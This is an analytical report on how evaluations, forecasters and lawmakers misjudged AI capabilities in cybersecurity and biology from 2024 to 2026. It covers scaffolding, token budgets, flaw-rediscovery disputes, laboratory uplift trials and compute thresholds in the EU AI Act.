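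On the memory corruption tests, the first 14 points came from using software that detects memory errors more reliably, which suggests that Meta's scoring had marked some correct answers wrong. After that, tools and extra attempts each added 6 points on their own, but together they added 29. This may be because a model with a debugger can pursue a different idea in each attempt instead of repeating the same few guesses.

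Weaker models gained less: with 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in Naptime and 0.19 with Meta's prompt. Smaller models had trouble using several tools in a row without a mistake. They also scored lower because the prompt did not include the fact that the program contained a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence stating this, the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

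This is a clear case of underestimation, since the same model did far better two months later with ordinary research tools. But it casts more doubt on Meta's scores than on Meta's conclusion. Glazunov and Brand also thought that models needed to improve substantially before they could affect security researchers' daily work. Much of that work is finding where to look in a large program, whereas Meta's programs were short and always contained a flaw. Bhatt and colleagues may well have been right that the models of early 2024 would not disrupt security, but a test on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 could have missed the breakthrough it was meant to detect.

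### A hacking test for high-school students

In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, players look for weaknesses in practice systems that each hide a piece of text called a flag. *InterCode* (2023) turned 100 exercises from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students, into a test for language models called InterCode-CTF. Published scores varied widely over the next year and a half:

- 2023: GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 tasks in the original evaluation.
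- March 2024: Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 in Google DeepMind's evaluation of dangerous capabilities.
- September 2024: EnIGMA, an agent with specially built interactive tools, solved 72 of 100.
- December 2024: an agent from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, solved 81 of 85.

These results come from different models and different selections of tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks, mostly because they depended on internet resources that were no longer available. But Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, also ran three of OpenAI's models in a setup based on the original one, which makes it possible to separate newer models from better elicitation. Each figure is the number of tasks solved out of 85:

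| Setup | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original style, one attempt | 40 | 26 | 49 |
| Original style, ten attempts | 53 | 43 | – |
| Palisade's agent, five attempts | – | 79 | – |

GPT-4o, though newer, did worse than GPT-4 in the older setup. The reasoning model o1-preview solved nine more tasks than GPT-4. Better elicitation raised GPT-4o's result by 53 tasks. Palisade gained only two more by having o1-preview write the plans, reaching the headline figure of 81 tasks.

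Palisade's agent used ordinary methods. It had the model write a thought before each command, showed it the full record of earlier commands instead of the last five, and gave it up to 30 turns. In the old setup, agents had often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it. The researchers also installed common tools that the model had tried to use. Removing any one improvement to the setup reduced the number of tasks solved by at most eight, so no single change explains the result.

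Turtayev and colleagues worried that OpenAI's models had seen some of the answers in training, because their agent occasionally submitted the flag of a different task. When they told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks may have been easy. Memorisation probably inflated the scores somewhat, but it doesn't explain the improvement well, because GPT-4o could already draw on any answers it had memorised when it solved only 26 tasks.

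DeepMind's low score is harder to judge because Palisade did not retest Gemini 1.0. Palisade's result shows that the test could greatly understate a model's ability, but not how much it understated Gemini 1.0's.

### Prizes for better elicitation

Both corrections came from people who had not run the original tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more cyber capability in some models than developers or testers measured before release. Palisade invited outsiders from the start, in two contests in March 2025 where anyone could enter an AI agent against human teams (Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*).

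The first, AI vs. Humans, offered 20 challenges over 48 hours and $7,500 in prizes. Petrov and Volkov had chosen the difficulty so that their own agent, which had done so well on InterCode-CTF, would solve about half, but it solved 14. Four of the seven agents solved 19. The best agent came 20th, which put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge.

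People who had just shown how badly others underestimated these models then underestimated them too, and a few days and a small prize were enough to reveal the mistake. One of the agents that solved 19 challenges took about 500 hours to develop, while another took 17. A third was Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming agent, with a prompt about CTF challenges.

The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was harder and much larger, with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams. The best agent solved 20 challenges and came 859th, roughly in the top 10% of all teams and the top 21% of those that solved at least one. Petrov and Volkov estimated that agents could solve half of the challenges that took a median participant about an hour.

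Palisade's version of Claude Code, which had come 21st in the first contest, solved only five challenges this time and came 2,496th. Its scaffold had no proper way to work with other machines over a network, which about two thirds of the challenges required.

Petrov and Volkov proposed that governments and AI companies fund AI tracks at some of the hundreds of CTF contests held each year, as a cheap check on their own tests. But when they invited nine start-ups that build AI for offensive security, none accepted, though one other company entered unprompted. The groups with the best private methods may have little reason to reveal them for a share of $7,500. Because entrants choose their own models, a contest shows what the best available combination of model and methods can do, but not how much any one model contributed.

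### Scores that depend on the budget

Even with a good scaffold, a model can also score too low if the tester stops it too early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that this had become a serious problem by late 2025. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments, run with the security company Irregular, that gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget, up to 50 million tokens per attempt. When a model's record of its work grew too long, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary so that the model could continue.

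About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens and fell somewhere between 10 and 50 million. Success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens allowed)

Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is a 20-fold increase, or about 4.3 doublings. Under this rule, the next equal gain would require another 20-fold increase, to a billion tokens. The rule can't hold forever, because no success rate can exceed 100%, but McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that all ten models they examined on 71 of these tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

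Low token limits were once reasonable because older models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so they wasted most of any extra tokens. Newer models use extra tokens productively, so a limit that hardly affected the models of 2024 can hide much of what a later model can do. The limit affects the longest tasks most, since the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a skilled person would take.

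The token budget affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that the best models had a time horizon, at an 80% success rate, of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had previously published a trend based on the smaller budget, so it had underestimated both how capable the models were and how fast they were improving.

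Cost doesn't fully justify the small token budgets. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,550 per model.

More tokens do not help on every test. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no benefit on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large token budget added only 0.3 percentage points. In the security tasks, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct, so it could keep trying after a wrong one. A real intruder would usually have that feedback too.

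Newer models account for much more of the progress since 2024 than larger token budgets do. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, which is still a large elicitation gap.

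### What older models could find

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company reported thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

Within days, critics argued that older or smaller models could have found the same flaws. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, reported that all eight small or inexpensive models tested recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active weights. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* presented such results as weakening Anthropic's claims. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, added that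 a smaller, cheaper model was "just as good" with more scaffolding.

Fort works for AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort disclosed that each model received only the faulty function and an explanation of what the surrounding program did. The models therefore didn't have to search a large codebase, which is much of the work. Even with this help, they did far worse on the subtler OpenBSD flaw. One model explained the flaw fully, another explained most of it, and a third classified the code as robust.

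A reader then asked whether the models could tell when someone had fixed the flaw. Fort tested six of them on the original FreeBSD function and the corrected one, running each model three times on each version. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version. At that rate, they would wrongly flag about 667 of every 1,000 sound functions. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a newly repaired function looks more suspicious than most. Still, only one of the six models was right every time, so when the others reported a flaw, it was weak evidence that they had recognised one.

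Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing had helped. Semgrep, which also sells security tools, gave five public models the whole file or only the faulty function, eight times each. With the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs for FreeBSD and 1 of 40 for OpenBSD. Given only the FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the flaw in all 24 of their runs.

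Semgrep used one plain prompt, whereas Anthropic had used a scaffold that ranked files, tested ideas and checked findings. Semgrep's result therefore does not show that these models couldn't find the flaws. Glazunov and Brand made the same objection to Meta's results.

David and Gervais (2026), of University College London, ran a more careful experiment in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave three models the right file for each of six flaws, tools for reading the code, and three attempts per flaw. The models found the assigned flaw in 6 of 54 attempts. Five of those successes came from GPT-5.5, which found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, missed the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, though a model of the same name had recognised it in all three of Fort's runs when given only the function.

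The models usually settled early on some other suspicious piece of code. They submitted 53 findings in total, but David and Gervais did not test the models on sound code, so the experiment did not measure a false-alarm rate. It may also underestimate the models. They could read at most 250,000 tokens in each stage of an attempt, a small fraction of what AISI allows. And the model listed as Claude Opus 4.7 had the identifier of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, so its single success is not evidence about the newer model.

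Later work supports a narrower version of the critics' claim. Fort, in *System Over Model*, used cheap models to scan whole codebases without telling them where the faulty code was, and detected the FreeBSD flaw. clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, reran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but among many false alarms. A review of the dispute, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, notes that Fort's scan found the simpler FreeBSD flaw but not the one in OpenBSD.

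Stronger scaffolds did better. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw that Mythos had reported first. The agent took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39 to run. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (August 2026), a researcher reports replicating Anthropic's findings with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1.

These results make it likely that people had underestimated public models, including one released two months before Mythos. They don't show that those models were as good as Mythos. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos and Opus 4.6 could each use up to 100 million tokens on the 32-step attack. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. The simulated network had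 no active defenders, so neither result shows what the models could do against a well-protected company.

Someone trying to rediscover a famous flaw also knows that it exists, and can keep adjusting the scaffold until the model finds it. New flaws are better evidence because nobody can direct a model to them in advance. The researcher published by APNIC reported finding some with public models. In late August, AISLE reported six in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after searches with systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had produced no publicly reported flaws there. AISLE has a commercial interest in the comparison, and one program is a small sample, but the earlier searches had clearly not shown that curl was free of flaws.

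## Biology: written tests and laboratory work, 2024 to 2026

A language model can attack a computer directly but needs a person to do laboratory work, so safety testers in biology need to know how much a model helps people as well as what it knows. Researchers have measured both since 2024, and experts have misjudged them in opposite directions. Models matched top virologists on a written test years earlier than experts expected. Experts then expected models to help beginners in a laboratory far more than a trial could detect.

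### Two early null results

In January 2024, the research organisation RAND and OpenAI each published an experiment on whether language models help people plan a biological attack. Both compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a model, and neither found a statistically significant difference.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) describes an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played the attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two models from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight specialists then scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, so a plan that was strong on one and very weak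 on the other scored low.

Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than teams with the internet alone. If the model had no effect, a difference at least that large would still be expected 87% of the time (p = 0.87). The margin of error works out to roughly 1.4 points either way, so the model could have raised scores by about 1.5 points or lowered them by 1.3. Teams with the second model scored 0.56 points lower than the internet-only teams, which was also not statistically significant.

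Mouton and colleagues concluded that existing models could not help with planning such an attack. The results partly support this conclusion. According to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, no team produced a plan that the judges thought likely to succeed, with or without a model. But four teams per condition are far too few to show that the models made no difference, and Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between the researchers probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did.

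OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4, and specialists marked everyone's written answers to five tasks. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift".

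None of the differences OpenAI measured was statistically significant. The company had compared many outcomes, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a fluke, so it required stronger evidence for each one. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that outcome.

The groups were also small. With 25 people on each side, a single test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if that effect is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. OpenAI's stricter standard required an even larger effect. The company acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects, so the data don't justify the phrase "at most". OpenAI also pointed out that in this field, missing a real danger may do much more harm than a false alarm.

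Some features of the trial may have lowered the gain. GPT-4 could not browse the web or analyse data, and a few people who had access to it never used it. The students had the public version, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal or a technical error. The biologists had a special version that did not refuse, which may partly explain why they gained more.

Both studies are weak null results, and neither counts as an underestimate by the definition used earlier, which requires a later success with the same models. Walsh noted that the same differences in score could have been significant with many more participants. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) still described research on the subject as nascent.

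### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 Jasper Götting, of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. Each question has a list of statements, and the test-taker must select all the true ones and none of the false ones. The experts answered questions in their own specialties, had 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts within their own fields.

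The marking understates everyone's ability and exaggerates the gap between o3 and the experts, because one error makes the whole answer wrong. If a question has five statements and the test-taker judges each one independently, a score of 22% means judging about 74% of the statements correctly, and a score of 44% means judging about 85% correctly. So o3 had a clear lead, but it did not know twice as much as the experts. The test also gives no credit for a partly correct diagnosis, which can be useful in a laboratory.

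This is evidence of capacity, since o3 answered the questions without a person's help. It does not measure uplift, because the test supplies the questions, and a beginner may not know which ones to ask.

### A forecast that failed within months

Before those scores came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the same test. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. When the institute and SecureBio made the comparison, they found that o3 could already match the top team in April 2025.

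The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents this result under the heading "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities", which the dates don't quite support. According to a TIME article reposted by WISH Pittsburgh, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. For most of that time, OpenAI's o1 was the strongest reasoning model on general sale. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini followed in January, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February. OpenAI had announced o3 in December but did not release it until 16 April. The nearest thing to an exception is Deep Research, a tool for writing research reports, which OpenAI built on a version of o3 and began selling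 to its highest-paying subscribers in early February.

The case is outside the definition because the question was about the future, and respondents could not yet use the model that met the threshold. The forecast was wrong by at least five years.

Many respondents probably still underestimated o1 and its rivals, since someone who knew that existing models were close to the threshold would hardly have expected them to need another five years. But the published comparison doesn't show whether any of those models could have matched the top team.

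### Eight weeks in a laboratory

If o3 could give better advice than most virologists, access to it might help a beginner do much better in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested this between June and August 2025. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Three of the tasks formed a core series that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

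Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, with safety filters off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group. The scientists who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

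Four people with models completed the whole core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of those without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the 6.6% rate in the group without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

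The individual tasks were more informative because more people completed them. The group with models did better on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, which 69% did successfully with models and 55% without. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them.

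An analysis not planned in advance combined all five tasks and estimated that access to models multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the best single estimate from the trial. It suggests that the models helped somewhat, and it makes a threefold or fourfold benefit unlikely.

### What forecasters expected from the trial

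The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). Parry, Williams and colleagues describe the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows each group's median forecasts for the share of beginners who would complete the core sequence. The last column divides one median by the other to give a rough measure of how much each group thought models would help.

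| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

These forecasts concerned models already in public use, so they can be graded as judgements about deployed systems. The prediction of 27% was far too high, because if the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The 12% predicted for the internet group was much less wrong, since a true rate of 12% would produce a result as low as the actual one about 9% of the time.

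However, the trial does not refute the forecasters' estimate of how much models help in relative terms. They expected models to slightly more than double the success rate, and a doubling lies inside the confidence interval. The safest conclusion is that the forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed with a model, partly because they underestimated how hard the work is.

This is clearest for the virologists. Their forecasts were the furthest off for both groups of beginners, but they expected the smallest proportional benefit from models, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. They were mainly wrong about people, expecting nearly a third of beginners to complete the core sequence with only the internet. Because there were only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups of forecasters are uncertain.

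Not every expectation was too high. Hong and colleagues had thought that growing cells would be hard without a teacher, because people normally learn so much of the skill from one another, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

In the two surveys, experts from the same professions underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its practical help, though the respondents were not necessarily the same people. After learning the trial's result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that a repeat of the trial would find a success rate with models of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The low success rate had surprised them, and they now expected it to rise very slowly, although the trial was too small to show much about the effect of better models.

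### Beginners at a computer

Unlike the virology test, the laboratory trial had beginners asking the questions and required physical work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, kept the beginners but removed the laboratory. They gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models, and the others had only the internet.

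After adjustment for differences between people and questions, the models' help raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is an increase by a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues say the models made beginners 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer, not of the accuracy rates.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, slightly above the experts' 22.2% in this comparison. Beginners with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests with expert scores. The written-test results come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models, but the gain from using models on the virology test is too large to dismiss easily.

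The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while beginners with models averaged 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because it uses the one that turned out to score highest, while the beginners had to decide which model to trust. But the 24-point gap on the molecular biology test suggests that many beginners overruled the models' correct answers or never obtained them.

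Beginners using models beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%. But a few participants had found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

Models did not help on only one set of tasks, a long virology design exercise in which the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that explained the method. The internet group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models would have helped most with finding the paper, which participants no longer had to do. They also report that some model refusals and an accidental omission from the instructions make this result less reliable.

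### From a correct answer to a finished task

These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The virology test measured how often a model answers expert questions correctly. The computer study measured how much models improve a beginner's answers. The laboratory trial measured how often a beginner with a model completes physical work, which may fail for many other reasons.

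A simple calculation shows how a large advantage in the first can become a small one in the last. Suppose that success at a step requires the right instructions and the skill to follow them:

chance of success = chance of finding the right instructions × chance of carrying them out

In a hypothetical example, a beginner finds the right instructions 70% of the time with a search engine and 90% of the time with a model, and then carries them out successfully half the time. Success rises from 35% to only 45%, a factor of 1.29, because the search engine had already provided most of the benefit and the model did not improve the beginner's manual skill. Participants' opinions in the laboratory trial fit this pattern. In both groups, people named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because video shows a technique better than text does.

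The models also frequently gave wrong answers in one of the core tasks, which required participants to work out which pieces of DNA and which materials they needed. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than participants without them, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. A virologist might have noticed the errors. This problem does not arise in the virology test, where a wrong answer lowers the model's score without misleading anyone.

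### Whether the beginners got the best out of the models

A low result in the trial could reflect the limits of the models or how people used them, and there are signs of the latter. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Two fifths of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

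Heavier use did not clearly lead to better results, which is only weak evidence against the idea that people simply needed to ask more. Hong and colleagues could examine heavier use only for the task of growing cells, and their estimate of its effect ranged from a clear disadvantage to nearly triple the odds of success. People who were struggling may also have asked for more help. The number of prompts is a poor measure of their quality, since someone who doesn't know what healthy cells look like may send many that miss the problem.

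Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests may overestimate how useful models are to untrained beginners, while their trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve. They warn against treating the trial's result as a worst-case estimate of the risk. One of the trial's authors makes a similar point in a post for METR (2026), adding that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial's participants had ordinary chat products, whereas the security researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores gave it tools designed for the job.

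In the computer study, the same kinds of model scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so poor elicitation is more than a theoretical possibility. The study can't show how much this mattered in the laboratory, where nobody could measure what a model would have achieved by itself. Adding a third group to the laboratory trial would help to separate the explanations. Beginners in this group would do all the physical work themselves, while someone experienced with language models asked the questions and passed on the answers. If this group did no better than the others, the obstacle would be the models' advice or the physical work. If it did much better, Active Site's trial would have underestimated models that were already on sale.

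But such trials are slow. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore calls the result a snapshot of mid-2025 and a baseline for later trials. The result is weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would help a beginner.

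## What lawmakers assumed about existing systems, 2021 to 2026

Unlike the biosecurity experts, lawmakers rarely predict test scores, so evidence that they underestimated an existing system has to come from their drafts, notes and definitions. The European Union's AI Act is the best source because its drafters began work after GPT-3 had gone on sale and finished well after GPT-4 was released.

### A law organised by purpose

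When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by "intended purpose", meaning the use a provider offers them for. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities. Companies that built systems for listed "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants, would have to test and document them. Chatbot users would have a right to know they were talking to a machine. Companies that built most other kinds of systems would have no new duties.

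The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, and a customer could use it to write advertisements, summarise contracts or rank job applicants. The proposal classed only the last use as high-risk. It would have required the customer who built the ranking system to test it and placed no such duty on OpenAI, although only OpenAI could examine the model's weights.

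Little in the record suggests that the drafters didn't realise what GPT-3 could do. Neither the European Commission's proposal nor the Council's drafts of the following year named GPT-3 or listed tasks that such a model couldn't do. The proposal's *Explanatory Memorandum* opens by calling AI "a fast evolving family of technologies".

A rival explanation is that the Commission borrowed its method from product-safety law, under which a manufacturer of lifts or medical devices declares what a product is for and then shows that it is safe for that purpose. This method doesn't cover a language model, however capable, because its maker doesn't sell it for any particular use.

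Slovenia proposed one of the first amendments to the EU's AI Act in November 2021, while it chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. The new Article 52a would have excluded general-purpose systems from the Act unless someone used them in a high-risk application. The reasoning, preserved in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), was that such systems have no intended purpose. The proposal listed their functions, including question answering, translation and the generation of audio and video. So the drafters knew that these systems could do many things, and excluded them for that reason.

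The list does hint at how they pictured such systems. It puts question answering next to speech recognition and pattern detection, as if each were a part that a company buys and builds into a product. People who thought of GPT-3 that way may well have underestimated it, but the hint is too vague to grade as a judgement.

France took over the chair in January 2022 and reversed course. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records that France's text of that May deleted Article 52a. Providers of general-purpose systems would have some duties if customers might use those systems for high-risk purposes. The Council of the EU (2022) explained the change as a fair sharing of responsibilities between the companies that make such systems and those that build on them. The change came six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not prompt it. In its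 explanation, the Council cited no new evidence about what models could do.

The Council of the EU settled its position in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT came out. A provider could still avoid the new duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 by including obligations for "generative AI models such as ChatGPT", according to the parliamentary briefing *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A 2023 Council note still described both institutions' additions as attempts to distribute responsibilities more fairly.

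The final Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider must document its models, and providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Lawmakers had greatly changed their method in three years, and ChatGPT's popularity probably sped up the later steps. But this doesn't show that they had misjudged GPT-3. The case falls outside the definition used earlier because nobody has produced such a misjudgement from the drafters.

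### A line drawn in training compute

Under the Act, a model carries systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, lawmakers added a presumption based on training compute. The Commission presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though its provider can argue otherwise. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵.

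In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Companies training models above it had to report their plans and safety test results to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Both thresholds were provisional until the Commerce Department set its own, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

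These thresholds come closest, in either record, to a judgement about existing systems. When Biden signed the order, no public model was known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, so the language models already on sale fell below the threshold, regardless of what they might do with better elicitation.

A worked example shows the difficulty. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold, and then spends another 1% on teaching it to use tools:

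9 × 10²⁴ + 0.09 × 10²⁴ = 9.09 × 10²⁴

The total is still below 10²⁵ operations. But suppose the tools improve performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Davidson and colleagues found that compute-equivalent gains of this size are common. On tasks where the tools help, the model would then perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold.

A scaffold such as SWE-agent raises a model's score without changing the compute figure. Longer attempts don't change the figure either, because the threshold covers only training. Counting them would make little difference. A model with 100 billion active weights performs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so one of AISI's 50-million-token attempts takes about 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the threshold.

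The EU's drafters anticipated part of this problem. Fine-tuning before release counts towards a model's total training compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk. The criteria in an annex to the Act include the model's test results and "the tools it has access to". The drafters therefore didn't assume in the 2024 text that compute determines what a model can do. But the Commission can designate a smaller model only if someone first notices how capable it is, and a test that elicits its capabilities poorly would hide that.

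### Capable models below the line

The weakness stopped being only theoretical on December 4, 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) made the figure its headline finding. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quoted the further detail that many of the models used "considerably less" and reported a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning.

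California's SB 53, a safety law passed in 2025, also uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model, so most of these Claude models would not qualify. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so they could still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

The disclosure also revealed a mistake about how much compute existing systems used. Four days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had attacked a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs as a burden on small developers. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about a hundred times below the compute of leading models, which would put those models near 10²⁷. Most of the year's Claude models used at most a tenth of that.

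backslashN thought this very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic first trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and lowered his estimate. But he pointed out that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶. If dangerous abilities appear only in those, a compute limit could still catch them.

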